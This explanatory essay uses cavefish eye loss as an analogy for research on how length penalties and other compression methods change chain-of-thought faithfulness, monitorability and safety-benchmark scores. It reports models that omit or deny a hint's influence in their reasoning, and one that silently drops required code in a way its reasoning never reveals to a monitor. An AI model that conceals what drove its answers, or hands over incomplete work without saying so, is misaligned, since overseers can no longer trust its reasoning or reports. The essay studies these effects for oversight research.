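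Darwin found it hard to imagine that useless eyes could harm an animal living in the dark, so he attributed their loss to disuse. The modern version of his view relies on mutation. In a river, a mutation that damages the eyes soon disappears because it puts its carriers at a disadvantage. In a dark cave the same mutation is harmless, so it can spread by chance (genetic drift). Enough such mutations will ruin the eyes, even if the fish gain nothing from losing them.

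Culver and colleagues discuss a formula for how long this takes. In a small, isolated population, the probability that a damaging mutation in a given gene has taken over by generation *t* is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−ut),

where *u* is the rate at which such mutations arise. If *u* is 1 in 100,000 per generation, P is about 33% after 40,000 generations and 80% after 161,000. Estimates of how long the cave and surface fish have been apart cover that whole range, from about 20,000 years, with roughly two generations a year, to as many as 191,000 generations. Drift may or may not have had enough time, depending on which estimate is right.

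The formula ignores migration, and surface fish keep getting into the caves and bringing working eye genes with them. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model that combines migration, mutation and selection. It shows that blindness can evolve by mutation alone only if immigration is rarer than mutation. Immigrants make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of the cave population in each generation, which is far too many for that. Geneticists have linked 12 regions of the genome to the difference in eyes. If each contributes equally, the advantage of blindness has to exceed 48 times the immigration rate for the blind variants to become the majority. At those immigration rates, a completely blind fish would need a fitness between 0.5% and 50% higher than that of a fully sighted one.

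Laboratory comparisons have found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish, even though Cartwright and colleagues think an advantage that large should have been detectable. They offer another explanation, first proposed by the zoologist Lankester in the 1920s, that fish that can see may swim towards the light and leave. Even if only 2% more sighted fish than blind ones left in each generation, this would considerably favour blindness. It would be selection against sight, but not because of the energy that eyes use.

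The eyes may also have shrunk as a side effect of selection on something else. Cavefish swim towards vibrations in the water to find food in the dark, and some of the sense organs they use for this lie in the eye socket. Yoshizawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression*, crossed cave and surface fish and studied their hybrid descendants. Hybrids with more of these organs tended to have smaller eyes (a correlation of −0.44). Two regions of the genome affected the behaviour, the organs and eye size together, so selection for finding food by vibration could also have reduced the eyes. But the two regions account for only about 17% of the variation in eye size among the hybrids, and they may contain neighbouring genes with separate effects.

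Losing the eyes does not by itself produce the vibration sense. When Yoshizawa and colleagues made the eyes of surface fish degenerate by overactivating a developmental gene, the fish gained neither the behaviour nor the extra organs. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) found in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae* that young hybrids with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark, so the cavefish's skill at feeding must have other causes.

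Genetic evidence also leaves open whether selection or drift caused the eye loss. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) reports that the cave variants of genes for eye size all make the eye smaller, as expected from selection, while variants affecting pigment cells have effects in both directions, as expected from drift. But Culver and colleagues note that mutations in eye genes may be more likely to reduce the eye than to enlarge it. Both reviews conclude that selection and drift probably acted together, and Culver and colleagues add that most studies have tested for only one of them.

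Eyes take a lot of energy to maintain, but that does not show that cavefish lost them for that reason. Similarly, if some kind of reasoning disappears from a model's chain of thought during training with a length penalty, the penalty may not be the cause, since reasoning can become unreadable without one. Researchers need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

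### When a costly ability disappears

The calculation for learning flies extends to other abilities. Let *b* be what an ability adds to an animal's reproductive success in its actual surroundings, *a* what the best cheaper alternative would add, and *c* the extra cost of the ability. An animal without the ability then has an advantage of

s = c − (b − a).

Selection works against the ability when *s* is positive. But if *s* is very small, the outcome depends mostly on chance, or genetic drift. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's rule of thumb is that this happens when *s* is much smaller than 1/(4N), where N is the effective size of the breeding population. In an example from Rétaux and Casane, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1% is a little over half as likely as a harmless one to take over a population of 250, but about 2,000 times less likely to take over a population of 2,500.

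An animal should therefore tend to lose an ability because of its cost under four conditions:

1. **The cost is charged.** The ability must actually reduce reproductive success where the animal lives. Fast-learning fly larvae competed worse only when food was short, and eyes may cost a well-fed cavefish almost nothing.
2. **The benefit is not credited.** Whatever the ability is good for must add little to reproductive success. Sight adds little in a dark cave, and a guppy that never meets a predator gains nothing from being able to evade one.
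3. **A cheaper substitute exists.** An inborn preference can replace learning when the right fruit never changes, and loyalty to one feeder may replace flexible foraging. If the task itself no longer matters, the animal doesn't need a substitute.
4. **The payoff difference is large relative to chance variation.** Otherwise a costly ability can persist, or a useful one can disappear, by luck.

These conditions apply when an ability is lost because it uses resources that the animal could put to other uses. As in cavefish, an ability that has become useless can also decay by mutation, or disappear because selection favours another trait linked to it.

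### How far the comparison goes

All four conditions have counterparts in training a reasoning model. The length penalty is the disadvantage, the answer checker doesn't reward the benefit to overseers, and computation inside the network is the possible substitute. Chance affects the scores because the model's attempts vary. In the earlier example, mentioning the metadata lowered the score by 0.06 points. If half of all attempts are right, the average scores of 140 attempts with the sentence and 140 without it would typically differ by about that much through luck alone. But a long training run includes many such comparisons, so a small difference can still add up.

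The most important difference is that a developer chooses a model's reward, whereas nobody decides what counts as success for a cavefish. The developer can exempt the reasoning from the length penalty, change the penalty halfway through training, or reward legibility directly. The developer therefore decides whether the reasoning's benefit to overseers counts toward the reward. However, rewarding legibility would not by itself make the reasoning faithful.

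Training also works differently from evolution. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection then acts on many individuals. A training algorithm adjusts a single network towards whatever scored well, so Kimura's threshold has no exact equivalent. The ability to write a chain of thought also takes no extra compute when the model doesn't use it. A model might stop writing out its reasoning without losing the ability to do so, just as a starving fly stops forming long-term memories. If training does remove the ability, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

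The animal studies are therefore a source of hypotheses about language models, not evidence about them. One hypothesis is that models under a length penalty would keep writing sentences that help only an overseer if the reward gave some credit for them. To test this, researchers could train models under different rewards and read the models' output.

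## A length penalty in mathematics training, and two opposite readings of its effect

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two open models that wrote long chains of thought on mathematics problems, with a penalty for length. They then planted hints in questions and found that the shortened reasoning mentioned the hints less often. In 2026, two other researchers scored the same trained models by a different standard, trained more models of their own, and found that reasoning became more faithful as it got shorter. Other groups have also tested how compression affects oversight, but these two results are unusually easy to compare because they concern the same models and the same penalty.

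Arora and Zanette used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Asking the models to be brief did not work, and it took training to make the larger one write less. When told to use fewer than 256 tokens, the larger model still averaged about 3,400 on a standard set of maths problems, compared with about 3,800 when the limit was 4,096.

### A penalty relative to the problem

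The reward for each response is

reward = correct × (1 − α × σ(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation.

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same problem, so z measures how long a response is relative to them. The sigmoid function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for a response of average length, 0.73 for one a standard deviation longer, and 0.27 for one a standard deviation shorter. The developer chooses α, which sets the strength of the penalty and must be less than 1.

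Arora and Zanette's version gives a wrong answer no reward, however short it is, and a correct one at least 1 − α, so a long correct response always scores higher than a wrong one. Under the flat penalty per token described earlier, a long enough correct answer could score lower than a short wrong one. Arora and Zanette's version also allows long reasoning on hard problems, because it compares each response only with others to the same problem.

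Suppose α is 0.2. A correct response of average length earns a reward of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a correct response one standard deviation longer earns 0.854. If the model gets the problem right 80% of the time at average length, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. To match that with the longer responses, it has to be right 0.72/0.854, or about 84.3%, of the time. Checking that adds this much length therefore lowers the expected reward if it improves accuracy by four percentage points, but raises it if it improves accuracy by five.

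The same calculation shows why accuracy can fall. A correct response one standard deviation shorter than average receives a reward of 0.946, so the model needs a success rate of only 76.1% on such responses to break even. Shortening its responses can therefore increase its reward even if it gets a few more answers wrong.

Arora and Zanette prove that this trade-off disappears in an idealised case. If a model can learn any pattern of responses and has a correct response available for every problem, it earns the highest reward by always giving the shortest correct one. For any α above zero, that ideal model would never write a sentence that helps only an overseer. Real training stops far short of this limit, so the important question is how strongly the penalty pushes models towards it.

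### What a disclosure costs

Take a sentence of 15 tokens in which a model admits that it copied its answer from a hint. Near the average length, the sigmoid rises by a quarter of a unit for each standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens and α is 0.2, the sentence costs

0.2 × 0.25 × 15/1,000 = 0.00075.

The flat penalty of 0.005 per token would charge 0.075, a hundred times as much.

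Chance variation easily hides a difference of 0.00075. With 80% of attempts correct, it would take several hundred thousand attempts with the sentence, and as many without it, to shrink the typical chance difference in average reward to that size. Arora and Zanette's training used 25,600 attempts (100 steps, each with 32 problems and 8 attempts per problem). On problems that the model always gets right, rewards differ only because of length, and about 6,000 attempts of each kind would be enough, though the model would still have to write such sentences often.

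The training problems were ordinary mathematics with no hints to disclose, so the length penalty did not directly select against disclosure. Any change in the model's disclosures on later tests had to be a side effect of a change in its general habits, much as cavefish eyes may have shrunk because of selection on another sense.

The length penalty can discourage general habits much more easily than it can discourage the disclosure alone. If reconsidering its reasoning adds 1,000 tokens to a model's response of average length, the added penalty is 0.046, about 60 times the penalty for the disclosure. A model that learns to reconsider less may then also drop the disclosures it would have made while reconsidering.

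The penalty for a sentence also changes during training. On simple school problems, the standard deviation of the larger model's response length was about 36% of the average, or roughly 550 tokens, so the penalty for a 15-token sentence would be about 0.0014. Training with α at 0.2 reduced the average length on those problems from 1,547 tokens to 263. If the spread shrank in proportion, the penalty for the same sentence would be 0.008 by the end, six times as large, with α unchanged. A penalty relative to a model's own recent responses continues to favor shorter responses even as those responses get shorter.

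### When the setting stops mattering

Training algorithms usually turn rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response did than others to the same problem. Arora and Zanette subtract the average reward of the other seven attempts. Many developers also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the widely used training algorithm GRPO does. With a length penalty, this division can cancel the effect of the developer's choice of α.

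Suppose that every attempt at a problem is correct and that the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response earns close to 1, so its normalised advantage is

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73.

The α cancels out, so a developer who sets it to 0.02 instead of 0.2 to make the penalty gentler gets the same push towards short responses on these problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) relies on the same property, noting that advantages depend on differences between the rewards in a group and not on the size of the rewards.

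The cancellation is nearly complete only when all the attempts are right. If half are wrong, most of the spread in rewards comes from correctness, and with α at 0.2, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses only about 0.1 in normalised advantage, compared with about 1.1 in an all-correct group. Normalising therefore concentrates the length pressure on easy problems, where a model is also most likely to be writing out of habit and not because it needs the text.

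Normalising makes the model change more with each update, but it does not make a 15-token disclosure easier to detect within such a group, because it magnifies chance differences by the same factor. When Arora and Zanette tried normalising, responses shortened very quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their main experiments. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) also attribute much of the lost accuracy to the optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. Their recipe normalises rewards across a whole batch of problems, which normally includes wrong answers, so length differences alone no longer set the scale. They cut output by over 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods.

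### Shorter reasoning, fewer second thoughts

The larger model's average response length and accuracy changed as follows on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (harder problems) and AIME 2024 (competition problems).

| Penalty strength α | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% |
| 0 | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% |
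| 0.05 | 746 tokens, 90.7% | 2,976 tokens, 91.2% | 11,328 tokens, 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% |
| 0.2 | 263 tokens, 87.2% | 2,121 tokens, 89.1% | 9,410 tokens, 52.3% |
| 0.4 | 133 tokens, 83.6% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

The savings were largest on the easiest problems. With the length penalty set to α = 0.2, the model used 83% fewer tokens on school problems and 27% fewer on competition problems. Arora and Zanette attribute this difference to waste, since response lengths vary more on easy problems, relative to their average. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, invoking apples, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic, before answering 2. The model trained with α = 0.4 answered in a few sentences.

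But some of the reasoning the model lost was useful. At α = 0.4, its error rate rose from 8.0% to 16.4% on school problems and more than doubled on MATH500. Both the model and an overseer could have used that reasoning to catch errors.

Training with α at 0 also shortened responses, by about 15% on average across the three sets. Arora and Zanette traced this to popular training software that averages the training signal over the length of each response, and so favours short correct responses over long ones. With that corrected, average length hardly changed. Developers can therefore put pressure on length unintentionally, and the α = 0 row is the right baseline for judging the penalty itself.

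Arora and Zanette also counted kinds of reasoning step. Verification became rarer, and the average number of times the model backtracked in a MATH500 answer fell from 19.1 to 6.4. Shorter responses have less room for either, so the counts alone don't show that the penalty reduced these steps disproportionately. The later researchers used the word "wait" as a marker of backtracking and found that its rate per token also fell as training with the penalty went on. They traced this to the training data, where the longest correct response to a problem tended to have a higher rate of such words than the shortest one, so rewarding short responses also rewarded less backtracking.

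The penalty has a different effect on a model that hasn't yet learned to reason at length. In a small trial, Arora and Zanette trained a base model, one with no earlier reasoning training, to combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. With α at 0.1, its accuracy peaked at 59.7%, compared with 67.5% without the penalty, and it took almost twice as many steps to reach its peak. The unpenalised model followed each failed attempt with a clause saying it did not work, while the penalised model wrote the sums in a row and then "Nope". A reader can follow both, so here the penalty made the notation denser without hiding anything.

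### Fewer mentions of the professor

To test faithfulness, Arora and Zanette added a hint attributed to a Stanford professor to each question. When a model followed the hint, they searched its chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The faithfulness score was 0.622 before training with the length penalty, and 0.583, 0.480, 0.518 and 0.515 after training at four increasing values of the penalty coefficient α. A model without reasoning training scored 0.301.

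These scores fit the worry about length penalties, but only loosely. If the penalty steadily removed disclosures, the strongest penalty should have produced the lowest score, but it didn't. Scores fell early and then levelled off. Some of the unevenness may be chance, which would typically move a score by about 0.03 if each score came from 300 hint-following answers, for example. That is close to the gap between 0.480 and 0.518. All the penalised models stayed well above the model that had never learned to reason, even those that had lost most of their text on easy problems.

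Shortening a model's reasoning could plausibly make it mention hints less often. A reasoning model tends to mention a hint when it restates the question before starting, or when it stops partway to write something like "Wait, the professor suggested B, so perhaps I should reconsider." A length penalty trims both kinds of text. Neither is an intermediate result that the model needs to continue, since the hint is already in the prompt and the model can use it without copying it out.

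### Mention and dependence

A keyword search doesn't show what a model writes about a hint. A trace might include the sentence "The professor thinks it is A, but I should work it out for myself", and then arrive at A for reasons the model would not have found convincing without the hint. A search for "professor" counts this trace as faithful, even though the model denies in it the influence that the test is meant to detect.

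The 2026 re-analysis therefore applied a stricter rule. A judge model read each trace and counted it as faithful only if the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Under this rule, Arora and Zanette's trained models scored higher as the length penalty increased, for every type of hint.

The researchers then trained two more models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using Arora and Zanette's reward and most of their problems. They tested both models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions with several of the hints that Anthropic had used. In both, faithfulness rose with penalty strength and with the number of training steps. Across all the versions they tested, it rose roughly linearly with compression, measured by how much shorter the reasoning had become on MATH500.

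They also reproduced the original result. When they counted mentions, their scores matched Arora and Zanette's within the margin of error for all but one of the trained models. To get this match, they had to experiment with the position of the hint, and scores differed considerably between the start, middle and end of the prompt. For most of their own work they put the hint in the middle of the question, where models followed it most often. The two headline results therefore differ in the position of the hint as well as in the definition of faithfulness, so the definition may not explain the whole disagreement.

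Both results can be true. In an invented example, 100 traces follow a hint. Before training, 62 mention the hint, and 20 of those say that the answer depends on it. After training, 51 mention it, and 30 of those say that the answer depends on it. The number that mention the hint without admitting its influence has halved, from 42 to 21. In this example, the penalty has removed mostly passing remarks and claims that the answer did not depend on the hint.

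Which score matters more depends on how the overseer uses the trace. A monitor that investigates whenever a trace mentions a suspicious input benefits from every mention, even one that denies the input had any influence. A person who believes the stated reasoning is worse off with a false denial than with no mention at all, so the second set of traces would be better for them.

The stricter score also has a weakness, because the re-analysis counts every case in which a model moves to the hinted answer, including those where it would have changed its answer anyway. Suppose 40 answers move to the hinted option, 10 of them by chance, and 15 of their traces mention relying on the hint. The score is 15/40, or 38%. If training makes the model more consistent, so that only 4 answers move by chance, the score rises to 15/34, or 44%, even though the hint still changes 30 answers and 15 traces still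 mention relying on it. The correction for chance switches described earlier would remove this effect.

### Traces of the same length

Anthropic had already found that traces omitting the hint were longer on average than those mentioning it. The length penalty might therefore have raised average faithfulness just by making the model write more short traces, even if the model was as likely as before to mention the hint at any given length.

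The re-analysis tested this by grouping Qwen3-4B's hint-following traces by length. The researchers took the original model's faithfulness rate in each group, then calculated what its overall rate would have been if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the penalised model's.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short traces and 20% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 30%. If the penalised model writes 90% short traces, the change in the mix of lengths alone would raise the rate to 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%. If its actual rate is 50%, the change in length could account for 8 points of the 20-point rise, but the other 12 points, or 60% of the rise, need another explanation.

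For the most strongly penalised model in this comparison, about 59% of the rise remained when traces of the same length were compared. At a given length, its traces were more likely than the original model's to state that the answer depended on the hint, so a change in the mix of lengths cannot explain the whole rise. The calculation doesn't prove that length caused the other 41%, because short traces may differ from long ones in other ways, such as the difficulty of the question.

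The researchers looked for an explanation but did not find one. They searched for a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness. Strengthening the one they found made the model more faithful, but reversing it did not make the model less faithful, and they suspect that it tracked mentioning the hint. The results on backtracking were confusing. Among traces of the same length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, yet training with the penalty increased faithfulness while reducing backtracking overall. Among short traces, though, the penalised model backtracked more than the original. One speculative idea is that a model sometimes goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it decides between them by citing the hint.

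A second test supported the same conclusion as the first. After a model had followed a hint, the researchers asked it whether the hint had been a significant input to its choice. They also asked whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a habit of answering yes would not distort the result. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This held even when the penalised model read the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the contents of the traces did not fully explain the difference.

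It is uncertain whether the result holds for larger models or stronger compression. The models have at most 8 billion parameters. The strongest compression left about 15% of the original tokens, and the researchers couldn't go further without damaging the models' abilities. In every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness peaked at about the same trace length and was lower for the very shortest traces. A stronger penalty might push most traces below that length, and faithfulness could then fall.

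### Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention

The re-analysis also examined whether penalised models took shortcuts on tasks unlike their training tasks, and whether their reasoning showed any sign of this.

In one task, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and found nothing wrong. Each model made 100 attempts, so the drop is suggestive but could be due to chance. The choice of method was visible at the start of the reasoning, so a monitor could have noticed it. When told to work step by step, the model went back to checking word by word.

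A code-editing task produced a less visible shortcut. The model received the code for a class (a bundle of related functions called methods) and had to turn one method into a separate function, then return the whole revised program. The most compressed model wrote the new function correctly, but on two of the problems it often stopped copying the class just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the rest.

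The model had left out only methods that needed no changes, which it would have copied word for word. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need a change, the model completed the task as well as before. Still, the user had asked for the full program, and anyone who replaced the old file with the new one would have lost working code.

A judge model that read the chains of thought could not tell which attempts would leave methods out, because the trained model never wrote that it would. This test is closer than the hint test to what a monitor does in practice. The omission was easy to find in the answer, though, and the penalty may have encouraged it directly. The penalty counted the length of the answer as well as the reasoning, so a shorter program also raised the reward. Applying the penalty to the reasoning alone would remove that incentive, but it would increase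 the relative pressure on the text that monitors read.

The researchers found few other problems. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, penalised models gave more curt refusals and fewer refusals with reasons, but the share of requests they complied with barely changed. In 100 ordinary conversations, a judge saw no clear change in confident errors, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

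### Incomplete or unfaithful

Both readings so far assume that a trace is unfaithful if it fails to report an influential hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava dispute this. A network's computation involves many simultaneous influences, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of text, must leave some out. They consider a trace that reports only some of the model's real reasons to be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

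They support this with tests that don't depend on mentioning the hint. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Among traces that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time for one small Llama model with one type of hint. In another test, they made the network unlearn a single step of its reasoning and checked whether it still gave the same answer. For the same Llama model, at least half of the traces the test applied to contained a step that affected the answer.

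They also separated two ways a hint can affect an answer. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the reasoning it influenced. If adding only the hint raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If adding only the influenced reasoning raises it to 25%, the indirect effect is 15 points.

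With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three of their small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The hint changed which arguments the model wrote down, and those arguments helped change the answer, so the reasoning was more than a justification made up afterwards. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the more pessimistic view that the model takes the answer and then writes a justification.

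Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often omit a hint because they lack room to mention it. Their evidence is a score called faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If 4 of 32 hint-following responses mention it, one response drawn at random has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, and a draw of eight has about a 70% chance of including a mention. With the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 90% at 16 responses, and the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and visual marker hints, drawing more responses made little difference.

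That is weak evidence about length. The experiment gave models more attempts, not more tokens per attempt, because the researchers thought forcing longer responses might push models into unfamiliar behaviour. The score must also rise with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time, whatever its reason for omitting it at other times. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure would produce similar curves for every type of hint. But if a model almost never mentions metadata, its curve for that hint will be nearly flat for that reason alone.

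Their judge was also unreliable. When they checked it against their own labels, it had found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned it. They repeated the first two tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

When a model trained with a length penalty leaves out a hint, the remedy depends on whether the model is saving space or concealing the hint. A model that is saving space might still give honest reasons, and might mention the hint if asked, as the penalised models in the re-analysis tended to do more readily.

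Someone reading a single trace, however, loses much the same information. In the earlier example of the patient with chest pain, the model could really have used every medical reason in the trace, and the reader still couldn't tell that the metadata had decided the answer. The bias is also hard to find by checking the argument. In informal tests, researchers gave other models traces in which a hint had led to a wrong answer and asked them to find the flaw. Even models that could answer the question correctly on their own often accepted the reasoning.

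An overseer could sample several responses and look for one that mentions the hint, but that would use up the tokens saved by the training. After training at α = 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,678 tokens per response on MATH500. Eight responses of that length would total about 13,400 tokens, more than three times the average for one response before training.

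## Six ways of shortening reasoning, compared on safety tests

Reasoning can be shortened by methods other than length penalties, and shortening it may have side effects other than fewer mentions of a hint. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods by testing whether the resulting models still refused harmful requests, admitted when a question had no answer, and worked in many languages. The methods change the reasoning text in different ways, so what an overseer can read depends on the method.

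### What each method does to the text

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model on mathematics problems to follow a token budget in its prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". In the version called L1-Exact, the reward is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

A response that is 1,000 tokens over or under the target length loses 0.3 points. A model that hits its target is not penalised for a 15-token sentence admitting that it used a hint, but the sentence leaves fewer tokens for working. L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit and favours correct answers that stay below it. Self-checking words were about half as frequent in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones.

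The simplest method adds "Be concise." to the model's system prompt without changing its weights. Such requests barely shortened reasoning in Arora and Zanette's tests. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked a Llama model to halve its reasoning on school maths problems, but the reasoning shrank by only 11%.

Their own method, TokenSkip, trains a model on shortened versions of its own correct solutions. A separate language model, trained on GPT-4's judgements, scores the importance of each token, and the researchers delete the lowest-scoring tokens before training. With about half its reasoning removed, the Llama model solved 78.2% of the school problems, down from 86.2%. Cutting the output off at half length instead reduced accuracy to 7.0%.

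*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) teaches a model to choose between a short answer and long reasoning with the first token it writes. A correct short answer earns 1 point, a correct long one slightly less, and any wrong answer −1. The trained model reasoned at length on 13% of school word problems and on every AIME competition problem. An overseer therefore gets either a long trace or a brief worked answer, rather than a shortened version of the long trace.

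*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge whether worked solutions were correct, without ever showing it a shortened trace. The model's own reasoning on MATH500 then fell from 3,790 tokens to 2,125, while accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. It became less likely to write "Wait" after a correct partial solution, but slightly more likely to after one with a planted mistake, such as 3 × 7 = 27. A model trained on short solutions wrote "Wait" less often in both cases. VeriThinker's pattern is better for an overseer because the training did not reduce the model's hesitation after a mistake.

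The sixth method is Zeng and colleagues' own. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They took pairs from two public preference datasets and kept those in which the preferred response was shorter and better. They call the method alignment-aware, although they selected the pairs for brevity and quality, not specifically for safety.

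### What a reader would see

Suppose that a model has worked out answer A but found metadata giving C. Here are three invented versions of its reasoning:

- **Full sentences:** "My own working gives A. But the metadata says the answer is C, so I will answer C because the metadata is probably right."
- **Summary:** "I got A, but I'm answering C because the metadata gives it."
- **Token-deleted text:** "working gives A. metadata answer C, answer C metadata right."

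The summary is half as long and keeps the admission. The token-deleted version still mentions the metadata, so a keyword search would find it, but it lacks the "so" and "because" that showed the metadata decided the answer. Xia and colleagues found that connectives such as "so" and "since" generally score low for importance, while equations score high. Token deletion could therefore lower scores more on a test that counts a trace as faithful only if it gives the hint as a reason than on one that counts mentions.

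Xia and colleagues reply that a language model can restore the missing words. In their example, a Llama model turned "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21" back into readable sentences, but it also added an equation, M = D − 5, that was not in the original reasoning. This addition is harmless in arithmetic, where the numbers leave little room for error, but a model reconstructing why another model chose C would have to guess more.

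Deleting tokens can also damage the reasoning itself. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that TokenSkip may remove tokens that a model needs to end its reasoning.

Reasoning can get much shorter and stay in ordinary English. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a token limit and gave no reward for answers that came after it. One test puzzle asks for the fewest miles Suzanne can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. Given 2,000 thinking tokens, the original model used 453 to understand the question and 991 to check a wrong answer, then ran out of tokens. The trained model used 166 and 324 for the same stages and found the right answer, 36.

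### Results for one model

Zeng and colleagues tested most methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks:

- HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests. The score is the percentage of responses that another model, Llama Guard 3, classifies as safe.
- AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is safer.
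- FaithEval, in the part used here, asks questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model admits this.
- MMLU-ProX consists of exam questions in 29 languages, scored for accuracy.

| Qwen3-8B version | HarmBench | AgentHarm (lower is safer) | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX | Length on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 | – |
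| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 | 19% shorter |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 27% shorter |
| "Be concise." | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 28% longer |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 26% shorter |
| DPO | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 6% shorter |

The lengths in the last column are approximate and come from working backwards from an efficiency score that Zeng and colleagues report:

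E = (new score / baseline score)² × √(baseline length / new length).

On HarmBench, the two L1 models gave 40 and 43 fewer safe responses out of 400 than the baseline. They also completed more of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm. TokenSkip and DPO gave only 14 and 15 fewer safe responses on HarmBench. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, chance would typically move the difference between two HarmBench scores by about 3 points, or 12 responses, so these smaller losses may be due to chance. The L1 losses are too large to explain that way. The evidence for the AgentHarm increase is weaker, because the 176 tasks are variations on only 44 harmful behaviours.

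DPO's safety score may have held up partly because the training shortened HarmBench responses by only about 6%. It cut length by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks, with accuracy almost unchanged, and Zeng and colleagues present the result as proof that a model can reason more briefly without losing much safety. TokenSkip is better evidence that shorter output need not be less safe, since it shortened HarmBench responses about as much as L1-Max did and lost a third as many safe ones.

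Safety improved on some other models. DPO raised the HarmBench score of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 71.5 to 82.2 and its FaithEval score from 68.4 to 75.2. It also raised the HarmBench score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 30.5 to 34.8. Results for model merging, which combines the weights of two or more networks, depended on the merging recipe. Two merged models scored 75.2 on HarmBench, against a baseline of 71.5, and three others scored between 62.0 and 64.5.

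Smaller models scored lower on FaithEval or multilingual tests instead. L1 hardly changed the HarmBench score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was only 21.5 to begin with, but L1-Exact lowered the model's FaithEval score from 51.0 to 34.6. Thinkless lowered another small model's FaithEval score from 53.2 to 36.4. VeriThinker left the 7-billion-parameter model's safety about the same and slightly improved its FaithEval score, but lowered its multilingual accuracy from 35.5 to 25.3.

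The efficiency score, E, can hide a safety loss. A pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe responses to 54.2% of HarmBench requests, down from 64.2%, but its output was about half as long, so its E was 1.02, which counts as a small net benefit. This case supports Zeng and colleagues' recommendation to publish the raw changes alongside E.

All of these tests measure behaviour, not whether a monitor could follow the reasoning or use it to predict what the model would do. Despite its name, FaithEval measures whether an answer follows the passage the model was given, not whether the chain of thought shows what drove the answer. A model could keep refusing harmful requests while its reasoning became unreadable, or comply more often while stating its plans in plain English. TokenSkip lost little on the safety tests but produces text that is probably the hardest of the six for a person to read.

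### Lost deliberation, or just more training?

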